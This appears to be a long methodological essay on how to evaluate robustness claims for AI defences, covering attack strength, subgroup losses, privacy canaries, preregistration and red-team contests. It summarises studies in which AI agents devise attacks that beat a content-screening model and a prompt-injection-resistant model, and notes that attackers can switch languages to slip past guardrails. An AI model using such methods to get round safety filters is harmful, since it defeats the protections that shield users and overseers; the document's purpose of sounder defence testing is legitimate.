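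*APEX* (2026) presents a defence for agents. Its designers tried an automated adaptive attack on one benchmark, found that it did little better than the original attacks, and left it out of their adaptive results. They disclose this and say that the setting needs stronger attacks, which is better than treating the attack's failure as evidence of robustness. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* similarly names the one defence that its researchers could not attack adaptively within their budget.

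Planting a weakness may be the most useful idea to transfer. A researcher could give a guardrail a known blind spot, such as a language it doesn't check, and see whether the attack finds it. The blind spot must be possible but not trivial to find, which she can judge by comparing the attack with random variations of the request. Zimmermann and colleagues encourage designers to develop their own such tests for unusual defences.

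### AI agents as testers

If an AI agent can attack a defence cheaply, designers have less excuse for a weak evaluation. The first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al., March 2025) gave agents 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it cut a defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. The best agent on the published code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51, and testing a defence then cost a few dollars at most.

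The agent's failures were often unrelated to robustness. It got only 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form, and only 22 to supply gradients. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. When masking made the gradient misleading, the agents never found a correct fix. A defence may therefore have survived only because its code was hard to work with.

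In the final version of the paper, also from 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that several agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones.

More recently, agents in *Claudini* (2026) wrote new algorithms for attacking language models, starting from more than 30 published methods and repeatedly modifying and testing them. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harmful content, the best published method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 new requests. The best methods from two independent agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. Each figure is the highest of many results on the same requests, so luck inflates them all, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of about 30 points.

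An attack method that an agent developed on other models and a different task succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded 82% of the time. The agent made most of its progress by recombining and tuning known methods. A designer who had run every published attack in the library would still have overestimated the robustness of both models.

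In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent that rewrites attack strategies beat the strongest existing method by 17 points on standard models, for only $116 in model fees. *Claudini* argues that this kind of automated search should be the minimum for evaluating any defence. This is reasonable where an agent can run the defence and measure whether its attacks succeed. But if the agent fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak, so the agent needs to pass the same checks as any other attack.

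### A criterion for attack strength

Before a claim of robustness goes to a confirmatory evaluation, the attacks behind it should meet these conditions:

- At least one attack targets the specific defence, and the researcher also runs a standard suite if one exists.
- The main attack finds nearly all weaknesses planted in the defended system, and far more than random changes do.
- For images, the attack always succeeds when the change has no limit.
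- Doubling the search raises the success rate by less than the smallest gain that matters.
- Every input on which a weaker attack succeeds and the main attack fails has an explanation. The reported figure counts an input as robust only if all attacks failed on it.
- The researcher reports every attack she tried, including those that achieved little.

If a researcher cannot plant a suitable weakness, as may often happen with language models, she should limit her claim to the attacks and budgets she used. For example, a confirmatory test can check the claim that a defence "withstood these three attacks with 500 attempts per request". Failed searches over text are not enough to support the much broader claim that it is "robust to jailbreaks".

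## Does the gain hold in every subgroup?

An average gain can hide a loss in one subgroup, and an attacker may be able to choose that subgroup. Suppose a researcher tests a defence on ten equally large classes of image. Robust accuracy rises by 2 points in nine classes and falls by 8 points in the tenth, so the average gain is

$$\frac{9\times 2-8}{10}=1\text{ point}$$

The defence helps slightly if the attacker attacks images at random, but it is 8 points worse than no defence if the attacker wants the system to fail on the tenth class. That class may be the one that matters most. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) gives the example of "human" for a self-driving car.

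Attackers can choose more freely among some kinds of subgroup than others. Someone who wants a car to overlook pedestrians gains nothing from its being bad at recognising trucks. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon can translate the request, so protection against that request depends on the least protected language.

### Hard classes

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, and an ordinary network recognises all ten classes fairly well. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) showed in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that adversarial training makes accuracy much less equal across classes. One of their adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy of 67% on cars but only 17% on cats. The table shows how adversarial training changed the results for four classes, all of which had 0% robust accuracy without it.

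| Class | Robust accuracy gained | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 65.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Ship | 59.2 points | 2.9 points |
| Dog | 33.5 points | 16.9 points |
| Cat | 17.3 points | 23.5 points |

The cat class lost more ordinary accuracy than it gained in robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model of two classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. Minimising the average error under attack moves the boundary between the classes towards the harder one, which reduces ordinary errors in the easy class and adds errors in the hard class.

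Newer methods can raise the average without helping the weakest class. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, measured both on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The table shows five of their methods.

| Method | Average robust accuracy | Weakest class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.44% | 16.8% |
| BAT | 48.18% | 20.7% |
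| TRADES | 48.17% | 25.9% |
| RSLAD | 51.25% | 25.5% |
| ABSLD | 50.25% | 31.0% |

RSLAD, which trains a small network to imitate a larger robust one, beats TRADES by 3 points on average but is no better on the weakest class. BAT, which was designed to balance the classes, matches TRADES on average but is 5 points worse on its weakest class. Zhao and colleagues' own method, ABSLD, modifies RSLAD by giving the small network more definite target labels for the classes on which it makes the most errors. This lowers the average by 1 point and raises the weakest class by 5.5 points.

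The same classes tend to be weak in many models. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, examined 17 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, using a score based on how large a change each image provably withstands. Cats were the weakest class in 13 models and dogs in the other four.

Shah and colleagues also found that models with higher overall scores tend to have a larger gap between their strongest and weakest classes, which they see as a tension between robustness and fairness. Their results look better for security, because the five models with the highest overall scores also have the five highest scores for the weakest class. An attacker who targets the weakest class would therefore still prefer one of the other twelve models.

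### Rare classes

The ranking of two methods can reverse on rare classes. Cho and colleagues compared AWP, a general method, with AT-BSL, a method for unbalanced data, on 100 classes of unequal size. AWP had the higher overall robust accuracy, 21.9% against 18.0%. But on the ten rarest classes, AT-BSL led, 12.4% to 8.5%.

Subgroup results also depend on the stopping rule. Cho and colleagues report that their method gained 20.3 points on the rarest class in an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. That figure compares the methods at the end of training, when the best competitor had dropped from 33.1% to 15.9%. With each method at its best stopping point, the gain was 3.8 points. With 1,000 test images, the 95% interval for this smaller gain runs from about −0.4 to 8 points, even before accounting for variation between training runs.

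Trucks were the rarest class in that dataset, and they are among the easier images to protect when the classes are balanced. A class that is both rare and hard to protect, such as cats, might do worse.

### Harm categories and languages

Progress in one harm category may not extend to others. Timm and colleagues found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four risk areas they found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more. An average over all five areas would hide this difference, so it would be of little use to someone worried about cyberattacks.

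Reporting a separate attack success rate for each language is not enough, because an attacker can try the same request in all of them. Suppose a guardrail lowers the rate from 40% to 10% in nine languages and has no effect in the tenth. The average is then 13%, but an attacker who tries all ten languages succeeds on at least 40% of requests. The researcher should therefore count a request as blocked only if it fails in every language. The undefended system has to be tested on the same ten versions, because ten attempts can succeed more often than one even without a guardrail.

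The same applies to types of image change if an attacker can switch between them. Talluri reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness across such types.

### The most exposed records

In privacy tests, the subgroup that matters can be a single person. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) object to averaging the success of a membership inference attack over all members, because people whose records leak do not care whether the model also leaks 0.1% or 10% of other people's records.

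One study measured a membership-inference attack's success on each image separately, using 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For every image, the study set the attack's threshold so that it wrongly called the image a member of the training set in at most 0.1% of the models trained without it. The attack then detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained with it. The usual calculation, which pools all images, gave a detection rate of 4%. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

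An average can hide a severe leak that affects only one person. In an extreme case, a defence could reveal whether one particular person's record is in the training data and nothing else. If that record is one of 25,000 in the training data, an attacker detects one member in 25,000, or 0.004%. Adding more records lowers this figure, but that person still has no privacy.

Few researchers can train thousands of models. Aerni and colleagues therefore planted 500 "canaries", records that imitate the most exposed ones, and trained 64 models for each of five defences. Their attacks detected canaries from 2 to more than 50 times as often as a standard test detected ordinary records. The attack detected 72.2% of the canaries for one defence, which trains its final model only on synthetic images. That was the second-worst result of the five, although this defence had looked like one of the most private.

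Which canaries work well depends on the defence. Against the SELENA defence, the attack detected 13.8% of mislabelled images. When the training data could also contain a correctly labelled copy of the same image, it detected 52.7%.

The problem extends beyond small photographs. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models in which the risk was concentrated in a small share of patients. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) adds that the attack was almost perfect for some of them.

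Tests of single records can also overstate vulnerability. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that training sets drawn from one limited pool overlap. The resulting models vary less than models trained on fresh data would, which makes members easier to detect. When each training set is half of the pool, their simplest correction doubles the variance. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would reduce the 99.9% above to about 90%, still far more than 4%.

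Jälkö and colleagues also show that when many records share one threshold, their rates of false accusation differ, which can distort comparisons between defences. The canary results pool records in this way, although canaries of one type probably differ from each other less than ordinary records do.

*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) notes that removing the records most exposed to membership inference often exposes new ones, so a researcher cannot rely on a single list of records to remove. She can still decide beforehand how to make the canaries, which are records inserted into the training data to test for leakage.

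### False alarms and missed losses

Checking many subgroups produces false alarms. Suppose a defence makes no difference in any of ten independent subgroups, and the researcher tests each for a loss at the one-sided 5% level. The chance that at least one looks worse is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

Testing each subgroup at the 0.5% level reduces the chance of at least one false alarm to about 5%, but it also makes real losses harder to detect. With 30 prompts in a category, an attack success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 18 points in either direction. If a defence raises the attack success rate in that category from 45% to 55%, a test detects the loss only 19% of the time at the 5% level and 4% of the time at the 0.5% level. A report of "no significant harm in any category" is therefore weak evidence that the defence does no harm when the categories are small.

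The size of the subgroups usually matters more than their number. Shah and colleagues derive a limit on the error in each class's score that holds for all classes at once with 95% confidence. For ten classes of 1,000 images each, the limit is 0.069, on a scale that ends at about 1.25. Covering ten classes instead of one widens it by only 27%. But for ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 test images in each, the limit is 0.41. Two of the five ImageNet models had a class that scored zero, but 50 images give only weak evidence about a class, even though the formula is cautious.

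### Which rule suits which claim?

A researcher could require a gain in every subgroup, forbid losses beyond a stated margin, set a minimum for the weakest subgroup, or test whether the gain differs between subgroups.

Requiring a gain in every subgroup is usually too strict. If a defence truly lowers the attack success rate by 5 percentage points in each of ten categories, a test with 30 prompts per category will show a gain in all ten only about 1% of the time. With 1,000 prompts per category, it will do so about 88% of the time. The requirement makes sense only if the subgroups are large and the claim is that every subgroup benefits.

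**No loss beyond a margin.** Here the researcher decides how large a loss would be acceptable, then checks that the plausible losses in every subgroup are smaller. For success rates near 50%, the number of prompts needed in each subgroup is about

$$n\approx\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1.64+z}{m+g}\right)^2$$

where *m* is the margin, *g* is the true gain, and *z* depends on how often a harmless defence should pass. For a margin of 10 points and no true gain, an 80% chance of passing in one subgroup (*z* = 0.84) takes about 310 prompts. An 80% chance of passing in all ten (*z* = 2.01) takes about 670 in each. If the defence gains 5 points everywhere, about 300 are enough.

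This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because the defence fails if any subgroup fails, and a subgroup that really loses more than the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing.

The margin has to be measured against the matched baseline. Xu and colleagues' 2020 training method instead limits how far the error in any class may exceed the same model's average error. A model can meet that limit by getting worse on its easy classes. It can also exceed the limit while improving on every class, if it improves most on the easy ones.

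Shah and colleagues propose that a model should pass an audit only if its weakest class reaches a set level. This suits deployment decisions, because an attacker faces the finished system, not its improvement over a baseline. But the lowest of several noisy scores usually underestimates the true minimum. If the true rate is 50% in each of ten categories, with 30 prompts per category, the lowest measured rate averages about 36%. Zhao and colleagues partly avoid this on a dataset with 100 small classes by averaging over the worst ten classes.

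A test for different gains shows whether the gain varies between subgroups by more than chance would explain. A significant gain in one subgroup and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the gains differ. With two equal subgroups, detecting a difference between their gains takes about four times as much data as detecting an overall gain of the same size.

Defence claims need the no-loss margin, because a defender usually can't tell in advance which subgroup an attacker will choose. If attackers can switch freely between subgroups, the defence also has to reach a minimum level in its weakest subgroup. An attack claim rarely needs either rule, because someone whose new jailbreak works worse for fraud can use the old one there. For attacks, it is more useful to report the average gain on a stated mix of requests and test where the gain differs. But if a paper claims that an attack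 works in every category, the attack has to reach a minimum success rate in each one.

### Why subgroups need names beforehand

A researcher who looks for subgroups after seeing the results will nearly always find one that supports her. If a useless defence is tried on ten categories of 30 prompts each, it will appear to lower the attack success rate in the best category by about 20 points on average, just by luck. A narrower claim that a defence works in one category may still be true, but testing it requires new prompts from that category.

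Dropping a category with poor results creates a milder version of the same problem, because the average over the remaining nine categories rises by about 2 points. It also leaves out the category that users most need to know about. A researcher who narrows the claim for good reasons should still report the result for the excluded category.

Some splits made afterwards are less suspicious than others. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) presents a defence that treats hard examples differently, so it might benefit only easy classes, but the paper reports gains in both groups. The split into five easy and five hard classes came from the paper's own data. However, the hard group (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs) is close to what earlier studies would have suggested, so those classes could easily have been named in advance.

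### A criterion for subgroups

Before a result goes to a confirmatory evaluation, it should meet these conditions:

- The researcher names the subgroups before the deciding runs. They include those an attacker could choose and those in which different people would suffer the harm. She merges subgroups that are too small.
- For a defence, she sets the largest acceptable loss against the matched baseline, and no subgroup's measured loss exceeds it. The standard error of each subgroup's gain is at most 0.4 times this margin.
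- If attackers can switch subgroups freely, as with languages, an input counts as protected only if the attack fails in all of them.
- For an attack, she states the mix of requests and reports the gain in each category. A claim narrowed to certain categories has to hold on new requests.
- For a privacy defence, she tests canaries designed for that defence, at a low rate of false accusations.

For rates near 50% and a margin of 10 points, the limit on the standard error requires about 310 prompts per subgroup. If both systems face the same prompts and their outcomes differ on only a fifth of them, about 125 are enough. With ten subgroups, a defence that changes nothing would fail the check about 6% of the time, while the check would almost always catch a subgroup that loses twice the margin. The confirmatory test is stricter because the plausible losses must also stay within the margin.

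If each class has 1,000 images and the two systems' results are independent, the smallest margin this rule allows is about 5.6 points. The defence that gained 1 point on average lost 8 points in the tenth class, so it would fail at that margin.

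## How can a test be fixed in advance when the attacker adapts?

A researcher can fix the rules of the evaluation and leave the choice of attack open. A confirmatory evaluation normally fixes the whole procedure, but attackers change their methods in response to a defence. If a designer names five attacks beforehand and her defence withstands them all, the result covers only those five, and the defence may still fail against others. Nasr and colleagues, for example, broke defences that had passed their designers' own tests.

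An adaptive attacker makes it hard to fix a test in advance mainly when the test evaluates a defence. To test whether a new jailbreak beats an old one, a researcher can freeze both, because the claim is about those two procedures. But a claim that a defence resists attack also covers attacks that nobody has written yet.

### Fixing the contest instead of the attack

Suppose a researcher wants to test a guardrail for a language model. She could fix these six parts of the contest:

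| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Access | Attackers can read the guardrail's code and query the complete system |
| Budget | 500 queries per goal, within two weeks |
| Goal | A useful answer to a harmful request, from a list of 200 new requests |
| Judge | Two people who don't know whether the guardrail was on, and a third who settles disagreements |
| Stopping rule | Work on a goal ends at the first success or after 500 queries, and nobody extends the two weeks |
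| Analysis | The share of goals achieved with and without the guardrail, and a 95% interval for the difference |

Within these rules the attackers can use any method, including changing strategy after every reply, writing new software or combining published methods. A good result supports a claim such as "attackers with this access and 500 queries per goal had a success rate 20 percentage points lower when the guardrail was on", but not the claim that the guardrail is secure.

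The designer freezes the defence before the attackers get its code and some practice goals. The attackers see the test goals only when the contest starts. If the designer repairs the defence halfway through, it counts as a new defence and needs a new contest with new goals.

An attacker may also find a way in on day fifteen. That doesn't change the contest's result, but it refutes any broader claim, so the researcher should report it beside the result.

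### What zero successes can show

If every attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible after *n* failures is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the success rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

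A bound of 1% gives limited protection against repeated attempts. If the true rate is just under 1%, an attacker who makes another 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The attempts also have to be independent, but an adaptive attacker's are not, because she learns from each failure. It therefore makes more sense to count each whole search or each person as one observation. If ten people make 30 attempts each and every attempt fails, the researcher has ten observations, and up to 26% of such people might still succeed.

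The bound also does not cover attempts from a different source. A human expert might succeed on the first try even after one search program has failed three hundred times. Timing matters too. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that if approval is final, changing the statistical test cannot stop an attacker who behaves normally until the approval comes.

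### What to freeze

Once a result has met the gate criteria, the researcher writes down the following before the test begins:

- the hypothesis, including the contest to which it applies
- the smallest gain that matters
- the exact versions of the defence, the judge and the analysis script
- test goals, and if possible target models, that nobody used during exploration
- the reasons for excluding a run, and what happens when a run crashes
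- the number of training runs, attack searches and human attackers
- which results would support the hypothesis, which would count against it, and which would leave it undecided

The last item is easy to neglect. Suppose attackers achieve 60% of goals without the guardrail, the smallest gain that matters is 10 points, and attackers try 200 separate goals against each system. The researcher could decide to count the hypothesis as supported if the whole interval lies above 10 points, failed if it all lies below 10, and undecided otherwise.

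| Goals achieved with the guardrail | Reduction | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 points | 10.4 to 29.6 | Supported |
| 50% | 10 points | 0.3 to 19.7 | Undecided |
| 62% | −2 points | −11.6 to 7.6 | Failed |

The intervals would be wider if they included variation between attackers. A more lenient rule, such as requiring the interval to lie above zero, would also be legitimate. Without a rule, she could describe the second row as a significant improvement or a disappointing one, depending on what she hoped for.

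*The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) shows how an undecided verdict can inform the design of later tests. It studies software that looks for security holes in websites and wastes much of its time repeating the same tool on the same address. In a preregistered pilot, a scheduler meant to reduce these repeats had fewer of them in all nine comparisons that were not ties, but on three of the four websites the three random seeds gave identical results. Counting each website only once raised *p* from 0.002 to 0.125, so the plan made the website, not the seed, the unit of analysis for later tests.

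The first confirmatory stage used nine new websites. Seven ended in ties, and the rules required at least five without a tie, so there was no verdict. The software had used up all its steps only on the other two. Moutesidis then screened for websites where this happened and ran a second confirmatory stage on ten of them. The new scheduler did better on six and tied on two (*p* = 0.016).

The remaining two had jammed the test software. According to the study's records, Moutesidis excluded them before inspecting the results. The frozen analysis script still required ten pairs, so its official verdict was "incomplete_pairs", which the paper reports. If both excluded websites had gone against the new scheduler, the result would have stayed significant only if both differences were among the smallest. A plan that specified how to handle crashes would have avoided the argument.

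### Thresholds that nobody could meet

A researcher can follow her plan exactly and still learn little if the plan requires something impossible. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to know whether a language model can predict from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be right. They first had to show that the model's judgements were stable, and they fixed thresholds for this beforehand. Two successive versions of the experiment failed, and the study never got to its original question.

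In the first version, the model scored four candidate solutions to each arithmetic problem, and Zhu and Zhang repeated some of the scoring. They required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the two rounds and got 0.40. The scores typically changed by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in about 84% of the problems, the four candidates were all right or all wrong, so their scores were nearly equal and tiny differences changed the ranking.

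In the second version, they sent a model 100 requests, each asking for a ranking of ten candidates, and sent byte-identical requests a day later. They required the two rankings to match in 99% of cases, but only 78% did.

No pilot had measured either quantity. For the second threshold, a pilot of 20 repeated requests would have been enough. It would show two or more changes 93% of the time if about 80% of rankings repeat exactly, but only 2% of the time if 99% do. Zhu and Zhang now recommend running a pilot, then simulating the planned rule, and only then fixing the threshold. The simulation should show that a good instrument passes at least 90% of the time and a bad one at most 10%.

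They kept to their rules, and their second test shows why that matters. Although 22 rankings changed, the model's first choice stayed the same in 95% of cases, and the order of any two candidates stayed the same in 98.6%. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported that the judge was nearly stable.

Singh had similar trouble with some predictions in a study of attacks on simulated robots and tool-using agents. One was that a certain kind of event would not occur in 40 runs without an attack. It didn't occur, but one run crashed and the plan allowed no replacement, so zero in 39 had to count as a failed prediction. Another was that, in runs where the attacker stayed inactive, the upper confidence limit for the rate of unsafe robot movements would be below 22.5%. With the 21 runs available, that required no unsafe movements, and there were two. Even if the true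 rate had been 5%, the prediction would have failed two times in three.

One of the registered values was a mistake in the specification, and Singh never scored it. In another experiment, the attacking software failed to process the results of the first batch and stayed switched off for the rest. Singh declared that experiment void and repeated it with new seeds. Singh reports all of this, which makes the paper's successful predictions easier to believe. But readers can learn something about the plan from most of these misses, and very little about the attacks.

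### A prediction that could hardly fail

The opposite mistake is harder to notice because the result looks like a success. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three prompt-injection detectors. Each detector scores texts from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to be attacks, and lets through those that score below a threshold. To measure how sure the detectors were when they missed an attack, Biswas defined severity as 1 minus the average score of the missed attacks.

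The study separates what Biswas fixed beforehand from what came up later. The primary comparison tested whether severity would stay near its maximum while accuracy varied between kinds of attack. It did, with severity between 0.99 and 1.00 everywhere and the share of attacks missed ranging from 1% to 97%.

But the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack scores below the threshold by definition, so severity could not have been lower than 0.972 for any detector, or lower than 0.996 for the one with the lowest threshold. Biswas points this out, and adds that the missed attacks scored below the thresholds by an average factor of two to thirty. This check is better evidence than the primary comparison. Two discarded versions of part of the test had also given severities near 0.99, so the result was unsurprising by then.

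Biswas labels several later findings exploratory, and these are more interesting. For example, one detector gave harmlessly worded injected instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 inside a document. This result could easily have been different, so it would make a much better hypothesis for a confirmatory test.

### How long should the contest last?

A fixed stopping point prevents a researcher from ending a test when the results look good, but it can also hide what happens afterward. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another and measured how varied its attacks remained, on a scale where 1 is the untrained attacker's variety. Before the first training iteration, Tava recorded two primary measures in version control: the change in variety after twelve iterations, and its rate of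 change from the third iteration to the twelfth.

Tava found that retraining the defending model only delayed the loss of variety in the attacks. After twelve iterations, variety had fallen to 0.50 with a fixed defender but only to 0.89 with one that Tava kept retraining, which suggested that an adapting defender keeps the attacks varied. After twelve more iterations, the difference had shrunk from 0.395 to 0.033.

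Tava had seen the first results before deciding to continue, and therefore labelled everything after iteration 12 exploratory. That label is right, even though the later finding is more important. A confirmatory follow-up could set the number of iterations at 24 in advance.

A confirmatory test would also need more runs. Tava ran each condition once, and the published intervals reflect only the choice of harmful requests. The two conditions had the same settings up to the second iteration, yet their variety already differed by 0.16. In three earlier runs with a retrained defender, variety after twelve iterations was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. The fixed defender's 0.50 is below all of these, but with only four runs to compare it with, the difference isn't quite significant (*p* ≈ 0.08).

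### Models that change during the study

Many contests use a commercial model that researchers can reach only through the company's servers. The company may replace the model, add a filter or withdraw a version while the test is running. Even without such a change, the same request can get different answers.

Zhu and Zhang first suspected that their model had drifted overnight, so they sent it the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Rankings agreed in 80.5% of cases within a day and 80.0% between days, so the model was already that unstable within a single day. Across four companies, the median agreement within a day ranged from 74% to 88%.

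The technical details that companies return with each answer didn't help predict whether answers would agree. Some companies return a "fingerprint" meant to identify the system's configuration. One company's fingerprint took 19 values in a day, and answers with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often than answers with different ones. Another's never changed, but the rankings still agreed only 88% of the time.

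Running a model on one's own hardware prevents it from being silently replaced, but its answers can still vary. On a server set up to give repeatable answers, well-formed rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was also handling other requests.

A researcher can allow for this kind of instability by making several calls and combining the answers. In Zhu and Zhang's simulation, two combined rankings agreed 98% of the time when each came from five calls, and 99.9% when each came from nine. She has to fix the number of calls and the method of combining the answers beforehand, because repeating a request until two answers agree would defeat the purpose.

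Testing the defended and undefended systems in random alternation helps when the model itself changes, because an update then affects both about equally. The researcher can also save the version name that comes with every answer and repeat a fixed set of requests throughout the study. The plan should specify whether to stop the test, restart it, or analyze the two periods separately if the company replaces the model. If an attack worked on Monday and the company fixed the vulnerability on Wednesday, the test of how general the attack is may have to end undecided.

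### The case for preregistration

A private written plan protects a researcher from fooling herself. Preregistration, which means publicly recording the plan with a time stamp before seeing the data, also lets others check whether she followed it. Preregistration is standard in clinical trials and common in psychology, but still rare in machine learning.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) argues that machine learning needs pre-registration despite its large datasets and separate test sets, because researchers make so many choices about how to define the problem. In one example, the task is to predict how often people will share a post on social media. A model that predicts whether a post will reach ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, since few posts do, but a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the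 variation. A researcher who tries both might publish only the first.

Their template has two parts. Before training any model, the researcher records the question, the outcome to predict, the input variables, the training and test data, any filtering, the measure of success and the baselines. After training but before testing, she records the final method, its settings and seeds, whether she has already looked at the test data, any secondary analyses, and every departure from the first part.

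This two-part approach fits adversarial work quite well. For a defence, the first part would describe the contest, and the second would freeze the code just before the attackers begin.

Hofman and colleagues tried the template on six doctoral students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several had to be reminded to commit to one option instead of listing a few. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values during training, but kept to the registered one because of the protocol. Five of the six saw clear value in the procedure.

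However, when asked what they would do after a poor test result, three of the six described steps that reused the test data, which the form they had just filled in was designed to prevent. The study is far too small to show how common this is, and it had no comparison group, so it can't show that preregistration makes results more accurate. It suggests that a form alone won't do much for people who don't see the reason for it.

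### The case against

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents objections to preregistration in a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny and Socart. The paper responds to a 2021 proposal by van Miltenburg and colleagues that NLP research adopt preregistration, with reviewers judging the plan before there are any results. Supporters hope this would make negative results as easy to publish as positive ones.

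Socart's most practical objection is that nothing stops a researcher from exploring the data first and registering the study afterwards. Researchers can register a clinical trial before enrolling the first patient, but most language research uses public datasets that everyone has already seen. Zeny replies that this is a reason to collect new test data.

Zeny's answer is stronger for attacks and defences than for most of machine learning, because new harmful requests are fairly easy to write and a contest produces new attacks. A dishonest researcher could still run the whole test in secret and register it later, unless someone else holds the test goals.

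Another objection is that preregistration would favour predictable research. Socart's example is a well-known study of how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages, in which the researchers could hardly have foreseen which patterns would matter. Zeny answers that such work is exploratory and needn't register. Socart suspects that registration would become a mark of prestige, and that supervisors would steer students towards work that can earn it. This is a real risk if reviewers come to treat "exploratory" as an insult, but it is much smaller if only claims that have passed the gate criteria go on to a registered test.

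Socart also defends researchers who change their minds. Suppose Ann and Bob both expect one method to win but find that another does better. Ann publishes the result as if she had expected it. Bob keeps looking for datasets until he has three on which his favourite wins. Ann has misdescribed her work, but Bob has misled his readers about the methods. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that preregistration should let researchers reclassify a study as exploratory. Ann could then report her finding honestly, and Bob would have had to name his datasets before he started.

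A four-month review of the plan is reasonable for a study of patients, but a language model may be obsolete by then. Time-stamping a plan without a review takes an afternoon and provides most of the protection against choosing the analysis afterwards. It does not protect against a bad plan, as the misses of Singh and of Zhu and Zhang show. A colleague would probably have caught several of these misses by spending an hour checking whether each prediction could succeed and whether it could fail.

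### Independent testers and prize contests

A designer who attacks her own defence has a reason to stop early, and registering the test in advance can't remove it. Independent testers don't have this conflict of interest, and they can keep the test goals secret until the defence is frozen. But they have to be truly independent. The "independent" reviewers in Moutesidis's records were separate sessions with AI systems under the author's direction. Moutesidis discloses this and warns that their errors may be correlated with those of the sessions that built the software.

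A prize contest comes closest to fixing the terms of a test while leaving the attack open. The organisers publish the attackers' access and goal, the judge and the deadline, and participants try any attack they can think of. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people succeeded even where automated search had failed.

It is harder to interpret a contest that nobody wins. The defence may be strong, or the prize may have been too small for good attackers to bother. The organisers can reduce this doubt in three ways:

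- They assign participants at random to the defended or the undefended system, which provides a matched baseline.
- They include a system with a planted weakness and see whether anyone finds it.
- They report how many people took part, how long they worked and what they could win.

Participants also talk to one another, so 500 of them are not 500 independent observations. Several teams working separately make fewer attempts but give a better idea of how much attackers differ.

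The results of one contest may not carry over to another. Biswas considered adding attacks from LLMail-Inject, a 2025 competition on prompt injection in e-mails, but did not. Most of those attacks try to steal data by triggering unauthorised actions, whereas Biswas was studying instructions that change the model's task or insert harmful content. The published entries also did not include matching harmless e-mails, which Biswas would have needed to check the detectors' thresholds.

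Paying for independent testing gives a defence's designer another way to select results. The designer could hire five teams and publish only the report of a team that failed to break the defence. If each team independently has a 50% chance of breaking it, at least one of the five will fail 97% of the time. The registered plan should therefore name each team before that team starts, and the contract should let each team publish its result.
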